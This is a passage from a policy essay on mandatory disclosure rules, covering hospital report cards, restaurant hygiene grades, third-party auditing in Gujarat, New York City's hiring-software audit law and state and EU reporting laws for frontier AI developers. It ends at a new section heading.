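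New York State began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in 1990 and soon added surgeons' rates. Pennsylvania followed in 1992. New York's early results looked excellent. *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Edward Hannan and colleagues, 1994) reported that the death rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell from 4.17 percent in 1989 to 2.45 percent in 1992.

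Surgeons can improve their reported death rates by operating better or by choosing healthier patients. Adjusting the rates for how ill patients are is supposed to remove the second incentive, but a surgeon can see signs of frailty that the formula leaves out. Suppose she has 90 routine patients, each with a 2 percent risk of dying, and ten frail ones, each with a 20 percent risk. She can expect 3.8 deaths. If the formula puts the frail patients' risk at only 12 percent, it predicts 3.0 deaths, and her results look 27 percent worse than they should. If she turns the frail patients away, she can expect 1.8 deaths, exactly as predicted. But if their risk without surgery is 30 percent, three of them can be expected to die instead of two, and none of those deaths will count against her.

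David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues (2003) looked for this effect in *Is More Information Better?* They used the records of elderly Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994 to compare New York and Pennsylvania with other states. Studying only people who had surgery would have left out the patients surgeons had turned away. The researchers therefore also followed everyone admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, because hospitals have little influence over who has a heart attack.

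After the report cards, bypass patients in the two states were healthier than before, judging by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year. Surgeons did more operations, but the extra ones were on healthier people. One clear benefit was that the sickest patients became more likely to go to the hospitals best equipped to treat them. Overall, though, heart attack patients cost more to treat and had worse outcomes, and the sicker ones fared worst. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

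Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein surveyed Pennsylvania heart specialists about public report cards on cardiac surgery in *Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care* (1996). About 63 percent of the surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59 percent of the cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for them. Yet 87 percent of the cardiologists said the report cards had little or no influence on their referrals.

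*The Effects of New York's Bypass Surgery Provider Profiling* (Peterson and colleagues, 1998), another study of elderly New Yorkers, disagreed about access to care. It found no rise in the share of patients leaving the state for surgery. Deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33 percent in New York, compared with 19 percent nationally. These results make it unlikely that patient selection explains all of New York's improvement. But they cover only people who had the operation, so they don't address the main worry, which is about patients who went without it.

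### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

Disclosure can also make disclosers feel freer to mislead. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, 2005) showed this with jars of coins. Some participants estimated the value of the coins after a brief look from a distance, and earned more for accuracy. Others, the advisers, could examine each jar closely and suggest a figure. When the advisers also earned more for accurate estimates, their suggestions averaged about $16. When they were instead paid more for high estimates, their suggestions averaged about $20 if the estimators did not know about this incentive and about $24 if they had been told.

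The estimators trusted the advice less after the disclosure, but not by enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. They earned less than when they didn't know about the conflict, and the advisers earned more. Cain and colleagues suggested that some advisers exaggerated to offset how much they expected estimators to discount their advice, while others felt that exaggerating was acceptable once the estimators had been warned.

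Later experiments found similar effects and some limits to them. Advisers in the coin experiment could not refuse the conflict of interest, lose a client or face a penalty. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, found that disclosure reduced bias when investors could pay to have a dishonest adviser penalized. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to have a conflict. Advisers who would have to disclose a conflict tended to avoid having one, and their advice was better.

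A doctor who must disclose payments from a drug company may therefore stop taking them, and her patients will benefit even if they never look up her disclosures. If she can't easily avoid the conflict, for example because her employer pays her for each procedure, the coin experiment is a better guide to what might happen.

### Hygiene grades and the illnesses they were supposed to prevent

For years, the best evidence that a simple disclosure could protect the public came from Los Angeles restaurants. In November 1997, a local television station showed hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. A month later, the county's supervisors voted unanimously to make restaurants post their latest inspection result in the window, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors deducted points from 100 and gave an A for a score of at least 90, a B for 80 to 89, and a C for 70 to 79.

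The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), combined inspection results with restaurants' tax records and hospital admissions. They estimated that hygiene grades raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. Before the grades, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5 percent more revenue than a B, which gave restaurants a reason to improve their hygiene.

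Higher scores could mean cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors, so Jin and Leslie used hospital records to check whether food had become safer. In 1998, admissions for food-related illness fell by 13.3 percent in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2 percent in the rest of California. After further adjustments, they estimated that the grades reduced these admissions by about 20 percent. They also calculated that diners switching to cleaner restaurants could not explain all of the improvement, so the restaurants themselves must have become safer.

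Fung and colleagues used restaurant grades as their model of a well-designed disclosure, and even Ben-Shahar and Schneider treated them as a promising exception to the general failure of disclosure. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades after the study appeared. Officials or commentators cited the study's finding on illness in 61 percent of the local debates that later researchers could identify.

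#### Nearly everyone gets an A

In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho analyzed more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten other places. San Diego had graded its restaurants since 1947. In November 2011, all but eight of its 8,941 graded restaurants had an A, and those eight had a B. The scores near the boundary between A and B looked suspicious, because 703 restaurants had exactly 90 points and only two had 89.

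Restaurants may have cleaned up just enough to reach 90, which would be a partial success. But inspectors have some discretion over how many points to deduct, and one told a newspaper that he usually warned a restaurant that was about to get an 89. The letter grade also hid useful information. A restaurant that scored below 95 had a 47 percent chance of reaching 95 at its next inspection, compared with 80 percent for one that had scored 95 or more. The numerical score could therefore have helped diners choose between restaurants that all displayed an A.

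New York City introduced restaurant hygiene grades in July 2010. The grades varied a good deal, but a restaurant's score in one year did little to predict its cleanliness the next. Ho suspected that the city's more complicated scoring sheet was the cause. He also found no sign that grading had improved health, judging by complaints to the city's telephone line and internet searches for "food poisoning". These are rough measures, and grades might have made people more likely to complain.

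New York's restaurant grades led inspectors to spend much of their time settling which restaurants deserved an A. Any restaurant that missed an A on its first inspection got a second one before it had to post a grade, and two-thirds of first inspections led to such a visit. Of these second inspections, 58 percent went to restaurants in the B range. Follow-up visits to the worst restaurants fell from between 8 and 15 percent of all inspections to less than 5 percent. The city was also hiring more inspectors at the time, so the worst restaurants may not have lost as many visits as the drop in share suggests.

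#### The salmonella outbreak

Ho's results did not rule out the possibility that Los Angeles had run its system better. He and two colleagues then designed a randomized trial of grades in King County, which includes Seattle, and planned to count hospital admissions for food poisoning. They found that admissions were too rare and erratic to reveal even a 20 percent effect, and wondered how the Los Angeles study had detected one. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reexamined the Californian data and added many more years of hospital records and reported illnesses.

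Jin and Leslie's health data began in 1995, shortly after one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history struck the south of the state. Investigators traced much of the outbreak to eggs from a single ranch. Egg producers introduced testing, vaccination and stricter safety procedures. Salmonella then declined across Southern California, including in Orange County, which borders Los Angeles but did not grade restaurants. The table shows reported cases per 100,000 people.

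| | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 25.2 | 23.6 | 21.0 | 20.0 | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| Orange County | 24.8 | 25.5 | 21.0 | 20.3 | 12.0 | 11.0 |

Between 1997 and 1999, the rate fell by 41 percent in Los Angeles and by 46 percent in Orange County. Northern California had not had the outbreak, so its rate was not due for a similar fall. Comparing Los Angeles with the rest of the state therefore made the end of the egg-related outbreak look like an effect of the grades.

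Ho and colleagues tested this by running the original analysis on the other Southern Californian counties as if they had introduced grades in 1998. The estimated effect of these hypothetical grades was a reduction about as large as the one in Los Angeles.

They also found a mistake in the statistical model. Jin and Leslie had used other digestive illnesses, such as ulcers, as a second comparison, in case hospital admissions in general were changing. The effect of grading should then be

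(change in food-related illness in Los Angeles − change elsewhere) − (change in other digestive illness in Los Angeles − change elsewhere).

The original model applied a single trend to both kinds of illness outside Los Angeles, although food-related illness was falling and other digestive illness was rising. With Southern California as the comparison, food-related admissions fell by 0.19 on a logarithmic scale, or about 17 percent, both in Los Angeles and in the comparison area. Other digestive admissions rose by 0.08 in Los Angeles and 0.09 in the comparison area, so the estimated effect is close to zero. The original model instead treated both kinds of admission outside Los Angeles as falling by 0.05, which produced an estimated effect of −0.28, an apparent reduction of 24 percent.

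#### What remains of the finding

In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply*, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that food-related admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They agreed that Los Angeles did not differ significantly from the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the grades might have had benefits beyond the county, for example if a restaurant chain also improved its kitchens in San Diego.

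Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, thought this very unlikely. The region covers more than 55,000 square miles, and the decline had begun years before the grades. Inspectors visited each Los Angeles restaurant only once or twice a year, so any benefit should have appeared there first and spread gradually. But the statistical model estimated an effect of the same size throughout the region in the first quarter of 1998. By 2019, Jin and Leslie had agreed that results from the corrected model were more trustworthy.

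The outbreak is the better explanation, and the 20 percent figure should no longer count as evidence for disclosure. The grades may still have improved health, since the margin of error in the corrected comparison with Southern California allows for a reduction of up to about 18 percent. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, so the evidence that customers preferred restaurants with an A still stands.

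Results elsewhere are mixed. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) describes a more favorable study of New York, where 35 percent more restaurants earned an A in the three years after grading began than in the three years before. Grades alone can't show whether grading worked, as San Diego's scores illustrate, and salmonella rates can change for reasons unrelated to restaurants.

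The King County trial gives cleaner evidence because the county introduced its ratings area by area in random order. Handan-Nader, Ho and Becky Elias reported no appreciable effect on illness, hospital admissions or food handling in *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design* (2020). The ratings may have encouraged the public to report more problems.

*Digitizing Disclosure*, a study of San Francisco restaurants on the review site Yelp, suggests that a narrower warning may do more. When Yelp posted hygiene scores, customers' interest in buying from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 percent relative to others. An alert shown only for the worst restaurants reduced it by a further 9 percent, and those restaurants became less likely to earn a second alert. However, an owner might avoid a second alert by cleaning the kitchen or by pleading with the inspector, and the scores don't show which.

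### Why some rules improve conduct and others distort it

Each of these rules gave firms a reason to improve their published records. The results depended largely on whether firms found it easier to make real improvements or to improve the record without them.

| What the rule published | Real improvement | Possible shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of drinking-water standards | Treat the water better | Sample where the water is cleanest |
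| Mine citations and injuries | Run a safer mine | Leave injuries off the record |
| Carbon emissions | Burn less fuel | Move production to plants that don't report |
| Deaths after bypass surgery | Operate better | Turn away frail patients |
| Restaurant grades | Clean the kitchen | Press the inspector for one more point |

Surgeons can refuse patients much faster than they can improve their skills, which takes years. A water utility can't refuse customers this way because it must supply every house on its pipes. The surgery figures would have been harder to manipulate if they had covered everyone admitted with heart disease, as Dranove and colleagues' analysis did for heart attacks. That measure would also better reflect the public's goal of fewer deaths from heart disease, whether or not patients have surgery.

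Rules also leave firms too much choice when they make publication optional. In 2011, Maricopa County, Arizona, let restaurants choose whether to post their inspection grades. According to an essay in The Regulatory Review, restaurants agreed after only 57.6 percent of inspections, and 48 percent of those that declined had an A. Diners who assumed that a missing grade was below an A would have been wrong about half the time.

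A measure must also allow fair comparisons between firms and across years. Tons of carbon dioxide easily meet this test, but New York's hygiene scores did not, because they varied so much from one inspection to another. Ho and colleagues cite a study that found a similar problem with school grades, which moved local house prices at first but had less effect over time because they kept changing for no clear reason. A firm has little incentive to work for a good grade if it is likely to lose it by chance the next year.

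Finally, for reporting to change what a firm does, someone who matters to the firm has to care about the results. Mine owners had published their safety records on a government website for years, and their safety improved when the same facts reached their investors. But pressure from investors and customers may not be enough. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a review of environmental reporting rules, concludes that these rules often fail to change behavior, and that the most promising ones work through the law rather than persuasion or the market.

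The successes fit that conclusion because each reporting duty was added to an existing substantive rule. Water utilities already had to meet legal limits on contaminants, inspectors could already close a dangerous mine, and the British plants in the carbon study already had to surrender a permit for every ton they emitted. These cases are good evidence for adding a reporting duty to such a rule, but much weaker evidence of what a reporting duty can achieve without one.

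## Who checks whether the reports are true

Mine owners could not easily falsify their safety citations, because federal inspectors wrote them. Under most disclosure rules, the company supplies the facts itself, and an outsider who doubts them has to measure everything again. Shen and colleagues divide enforcement into finding firms that failed to report and finding reports that are false. An agency with a list of every firm that must report can find the missing reports with a spreadsheet. It needs inspectors, laboratories or access to company records to find the false ones, because a false report looks much like a true one.

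### When silence is cheaper than honesty

Suppose a firm has an unfavorable fact to report. If it stays silent, there is a chance *p* that the agency will catch it and impose a fine *F*, so its expected penalty is *pF*. If it reports honestly, it gives evidence to people who might sue. Call the expected cost of those extra lawsuits *L*. Silence is cheaper whenever

*pF* < *L*.

New York City's law on hiring software, for example, allows fines of up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. If the city catches one in twenty employers that fail to publish their audits, the expected penalty for a year is about $27,000. Suppose an employer's audit shows that its software favors men, and publishing it would add ten percentage points to the chance of a discrimination suit costing $2 million. Publishing would then have an expected cost of $200,000, about seven times the expected penalty. To make publishing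 the less expensive choice, the city would have to catch 37 percent of employers that don't publish or raise the maximum fine above $4 million a year.

An employer with flattering results has little to fear from a lawsuit, so it will publish. The published reports will then make employers as a whole look better than they are, even if every report is accurate. Shen and colleagues also expect some AI developers to stay silent, because describing their training data may help copyright owners sue them.

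A firm can also publish a false report, which avoids both the lawsuits that the truth might bring and the fine for not reporting, at least until someone checks the figures. The penalties for lying are usually heavier than those for silence, but lying is usually harder to detect. Weighing penalties against the chance of detection leaves out conscience and reputation, and many firms obey the law without doing it. These incentives matter most for firms with the most damaging facts to disclose.

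### Nutrition labels

In *The Varieties and Limits of Transparency in U.S. Food Law* (2014), the law professor Lisa Heinzerling argues that divided authority and thin budgets make U.S. food labeling, often a model for reformers in other fields, including AI, much weaker than it looks. She counts at least ten federal agencies with rules on what sellers may say about food. The FDA oversees the labels on about 80 percent of foods, the Department of Agriculture covers others, such as meat and poultry, and the Federal Trade Commission polices advertising.

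GAO's *Food Labeling* (2008) examined the FDA's part in checking food labels. Between 2001 and 2007, the number of American food firms under the agency's authority grew from about 51,000 to more than 65,000, while the number it inspected fell to about 14,600 a year. Inspectors mainly checked food safety, and their guidance called for them to look at three labels at each inspection. The agency's labeling office had the equivalent of about ten full-time staff working on food labels.

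Over ten years, labeling violations led to 21 court seizures and two injunctions, one of them against a bakery with a 20-year history of breaking FDA rules. Critics who cite only the two injunctions understate enforcement, because the FDA also turned away about 2,500 imported product lines a year for labeling violations. But most of those violations were easy to see, such as a missing nutrition panel or a label without English. Only 2 percent involved false or misleading information, though another 13 percent concerned weights or counts.

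Nobody can tell by looking at a package whether its vitamin figures are correct. The FDA tested 300 randomly chosen products in 1994 and another 300 in 1996, and found that 87 and 91 percent of the nutrient values were within the margin it allows. Vitamin A was outside the margin in nearly half the samples both times. Vitamin C was outside it in 48 percent of samples in 1994 but only 12 percent in 1996. When GAO reported in 2008, the FDA had done no random testing since 1996 and had no plans to resume. According to The Regulatory Review's *Bringing Transparency Back to U.S. Food Law* (2015), Heinzerling thought the Department of Agriculture had apparently given up random sampling too.

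The FDA kept testing foods that looked suspicious, and 24 percent of the 1,651 samples it took from 2000 to 2006 were in violation. That figure is a poor estimate of the violation rate for labels in general, because inspectors often chose products with obvious faults, such as a candy bar whose label listed no fat or sugar.

The random tests support more trust in nutrition labels than critics usually allow. Most of the numbers were about right even though hardly anyone was checking them, and some of the errors were probably innocent, since the vitamins in a crop vary with soil and weather. Judging by the penalty sum, one reason may be that food companies are seldom sued over an honest calorie count, so most gain little by hiding it. But the evidence is 30 years old, and only new random samples could show whether it still holds.

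Federal law gives shoppers no right to sue over a false label. Some sue under state consumer laws instead, which is slow and expensive. A competitor can sue under a federal law against false advertising, as the juice maker POM Wonderful did over a Coca-Cola drink sold as pomegranate and blueberry that contained very little of either. The Supreme Court let the case proceed in 2014, but a jury later sided with Coca-Cola. POM was not a neutral enforcer, since the Federal Trade Commission was pursuing it over its own health claims.

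### New York City's law on hiring software

Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to software that scores or sorts candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor compare its results by sex and race every year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool, but the law does not forbid using a biased one.

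In practice the employer decides whether the law covers it. The duties apply only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. A company whose recruiters decide by the score alone must therefore publish an audit, while one that uses the same program but gives equal weight to an interview need not. Applicants cannot see how much weight the employer gave the score.

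Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, recruited 155 students to look for audits and notices on employers' websites in the fall of 2023, as a job seeker might. The students spent up to half an hour on each of 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Some employers had no openings in the city at the time, but among the 267 that did, only 14 had posted an audit.

The students could not tell from their search how many of the roughly 95 percent of employers without an audit on their websites were breaking the law. An employer in this group may not use such software, may use it in a way the law does not cover, may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have commissioned an audit and not published it, told applicants by email, or posted the documents somewhere the students did not look. Only some of these are violations.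 Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere.

This also defeats the unraveling argument, in which readers assume the worst about a firm that discloses nothing. Applicants have no reason to suspect an employer without an audit when most employers have none and many have a good excuse.

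#### What the published audits contain

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.8. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, though not as proof.

Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with two ratios below 0.8, although it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool. These findings fit what the penalty sum would predict, but they do not prove that employers are hiding bad results.

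Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later gathered every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all, for *Auditing the Audits*. Slightly more than half contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so some employers do publish unflattering figures. Data quality was the larger problem. When an employer has too few real applicants to analyze, the law lets the auditor use test data, and some auditors used scores from a random-number generator, which can't show how the software treats people.

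Most audits also lacked the sex or race of some applicants, and even a small gap can change the results a lot. Suppose another 50 people applied in the example above without stating their sex. If all 50 were women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150, and their impact ratio would drop from 0.8 to 0.53. If all 50 were women and all advanced, the ratio would rise to 1.2. On worst-case assumptions like these, 70 percent of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could test might be below 0.8. If the missing applicants instead resembled the others in sex and race, the share would be 28 percent.

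#### The audit of the enforcers

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection waits for complaints before it acts, and an applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her is unlikely to complain. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's complaint line, and 75 percent never reached the department.

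The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. If all 17 were real, the department caught about 6 percent of the violations in those audits, and it was presumably even less likely to catch an employer that had posted nothing. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including handling complaints better and, in some cases, asking employers to demonstrate their software.

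### Changing who hires the auditor

Local Law 144 requires an auditor with no financial stake in the employer, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor. Companies in the United States also choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much this incentive can matter.

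Since 1996, Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. An auditor could not work for the same factory more than three years in a row, and one who filed false reports could lose its certification. But factories paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

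In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test new incentives for auditors at 473 factories. They left about half the factories under the usual system and applied the new incentives at the rest for two years.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
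| Who paid | The factory | A central fund, at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees |
| Who rechecked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20 percent |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for the more accurate auditors in the second year |

To measure the auditors' honesty, the researchers also had the colleges make unannounced checks at factories under the usual system. At these factories, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely put a pollutant within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than a suspiciously clean result. Such false readings were 80 percent less common under the reformed system. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully when the factory wasn't paying them, so the difference came from the incentives rather than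 from better auditors.

Factories in the reformed group also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants had made most of the cuts. They had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations.

This evidence is unusually strong because Duflo and colleagues assigned the factories at random and measured the effect on pollution itself. Because the changes came together, the experiment can't show which mattered most. For example, rechecking audits without randomly assigning the auditors might achieve little if a factory could still reward a lenient auditor with more work. The result also depended on a regulator that would act on a bad report. Local Law 144 lacks this because it sets no limit on bias.

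The reform also did not solve the problem of missing reports. About 30 percent of the factories in each group filed no audit in a typical year. Some had closed or said that the rule did not apply to them, and others risked a penalty. Someone other than an auditor has to pursue the factories that never hire one.

### What the Constitution lets a government demand

Lawmakers who find reports vague or evasive may want to dictate exactly what companies must say. In the United States, the First Amendment limits their power to do so, because freedom of speech includes a right not to speak.

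The leading case is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to mention those costs. Under *Zauderer*, a government may require a business to give "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms on which it offers its services. The requirement must be reasonably related to preventing deception and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. Some appeals courts have since accepted other purposes, such as telling shoppers which country their meat came from.

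A requirement that falls outside *Zauderer* faces a harder test. Few laws survive the strictest version, in which the government must show that it has a compelling reason and no less restrictive way to achieve its aim.

The appeals court that had rejected the "DRC conflict free" statement in the conflict-minerals rule reheard the case in 2015. It held by two votes to one that *Zauderer* covers advertising and product labels, but not a statement that a company must make in a report to the SEC and on its website. The majority also thought the phrase was neither purely factual nor uncontroversial, because it implied that a company shared the moral blame for a war. The court left in place the duties to investigate the minerals and file a report, but struck down the required statement, which a shopper might have understood at a glance.

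*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) applied similar reasoning to a California law. The law required large social media companies to report twice a year whether and how their rules defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and other contested categories, and how much content they had acted against in each. X, formerly Twitter, sued. The federal appeals court for the western states held that requiring these reports probably violated the First Amendment, because it compelled companies to reveal their opinions on controversial political subjects. The court suggested that California might instead ask companies whether they moderate certain kinds of content, without making them define those kinds. In 2025 the state settled and agreed not to enforce the disputed provisions.

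After these rulings, it is legally safest for a government to require plain facts about a company's own products, such as a price, an ingredient or a count of injuries. These facts are also the easiest for an inspector to check. A law requiring employers to publish an impact ratio is therefore probably safer than one requiring them to declare whether their software is biased. But even a scientific statement can be too controversial to require. In 2023 the same western court blocked California from requiring a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, because most regulators disagreed with the agency that had called it a probable carcinogen.

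Courts still disagree about how broadly *Zauderer* applies. In 2022 a different appeals court relied on it to uphold a Texas law that requires social media companies to publish figures on the content they remove. The Supreme Court set that decision aside in 2024 for other reasons. The AI company xAI has since raised a free-speech objection to California's law on training data.

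## What AI companies must report, and what their training-data summaries show

The law xAI is fighting is one of several that make AI companies report on their models. Three American states have passed reporting laws for developers of the most powerful models. California has a separate law, AB 2013, on the data that developers use to train generative AI. The European Union has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The table shows where these rules stood in December 2026.

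| Law | In force | Who must report | What they publish | What they send to an authority | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | January 2026 | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Safety framework, model reports | Safety incidents, summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | January 2027 | As in California | As in California | As in California, plus registration | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
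| SB 315 (Illinois) | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | As in California | As in California, plus an audit report | As in New York, plus the audit report | As in New York |
| AB 2013 (California) | January 2026 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | Training-data summary | Nothing | None of its own; another state law allows $2,500 per violation |
| EU AI Act | August 2025; fines since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models | Training-data summary | Technical documents on request; serious incidents for the most powerful models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

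### The state laws on frontier models

All three state laws define a frontier developer as a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A chip performing a quadrillion operations a second would take about 3,200 years to do that many. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. The duties mainly concern "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Examples include the risk that a model will help someone make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control.

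The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer to publish a report with each new model. Smaller developers need to provide only basic information: their website, a way to contact them, the release date, the model's languages and kinds of output, its intended uses, and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit such risks.

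SB 53 is more than a disclosure law, because the state can penalize a company that doesn't follow its own framework. But companies write their own frameworks and can change them, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The most sensitive reports go only to officials. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The public cannot obtain these summaries, or reports of safety incidents, through a records request. A developer may also redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years.

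Only the Attorney General can seek a penalty under the Act, and only against large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that published no model report would be breaking the law without risking that penalty. For a large developer, a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version, closer to California's law, in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the remaining differences. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and large developers must register with the state and pay for the office that oversees them. That office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which can write detailed rules and so could prescribe a common format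 for model reports without new legislation, a power that California's agency lacks.

Illinois added a yearly outside audit of whether a large developer has complied with the law. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid copying and restrict note-taking. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that led to many false readings at factories in Gujarat. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to have both audit experience and knowledge of AI safety, so the developer may not have many auditors to choose from.

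Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws amount to one rule or several. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork. The definitions and most of the documents match, so a company can write one framework for all three states, but it will still face different deadlines and regulators. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, but an executive order cannot overturn a state law. That would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

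Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the EU AI Act makes developers send information comparable to much of what California makes them publish directly to regulators, who can ask follow-up questions. The main exception is the training-data summary, which developers must publish. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's November 2025 plan to delay parts of the Act mainly concerned "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, and did not change these dates.

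### Why California chose disclosure

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take safety precautions and hire auditors, and would have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of what people used them for. He then asked a group of academics to advise him, and they published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

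The June 2025 report recommended that the state "trust but verify". It drew on the history of tobacco and fossil fuels, where companies had known of dangers long before the public did. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains the reasoning as a response to an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that a detailed rule may fix the wrong practice in law, but a government that waits for certainty leaves people exposed to serious harm. The companies have most of the relevant expertise, so the state should let them design their own safeguards, make them disclose the evidence behind those safeguards, and have public bodies check it. Officials can write better rules later.

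On this reasoning, SB 53 can succeed even if no ordinary user ever reads a safety framework, because its most important reader is the government. The evidence on unread privacy policies is therefore a weak objection to it. A better objection is that the law relies far more on trust than on verification. SB 53 does not require audits or give officials any new power to test models. Each company reports on risks it has assessed by its own methods, so the reports are hard to compare. Ziosi and the other writers accept that California must strengthen its ability to carry out evaluations, and they describe SB 53 as a first step. They have reason to favor the law, since one of them helped lead the 2025 report and has since joined Anthropic, and another now works for the office that receives the companies' reports.

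The legislature also softened SB 53 before passing it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists amendments that simplified the disclosures, exempted misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million. Lawmakers acknowledged in the Act's findings that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all reported consistently or in enough detail. They also wrote that safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care", which a reporting law cannot guarantee.

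If disclosure is meant to gather evidence, it succeeds when officials learn enough to write better rules. The public will have little information for judging whether they do. The Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on safety incidents from January 2027, but it will combine the details and leave out the companies' names.

### What a novelist can learn from a training-data summary

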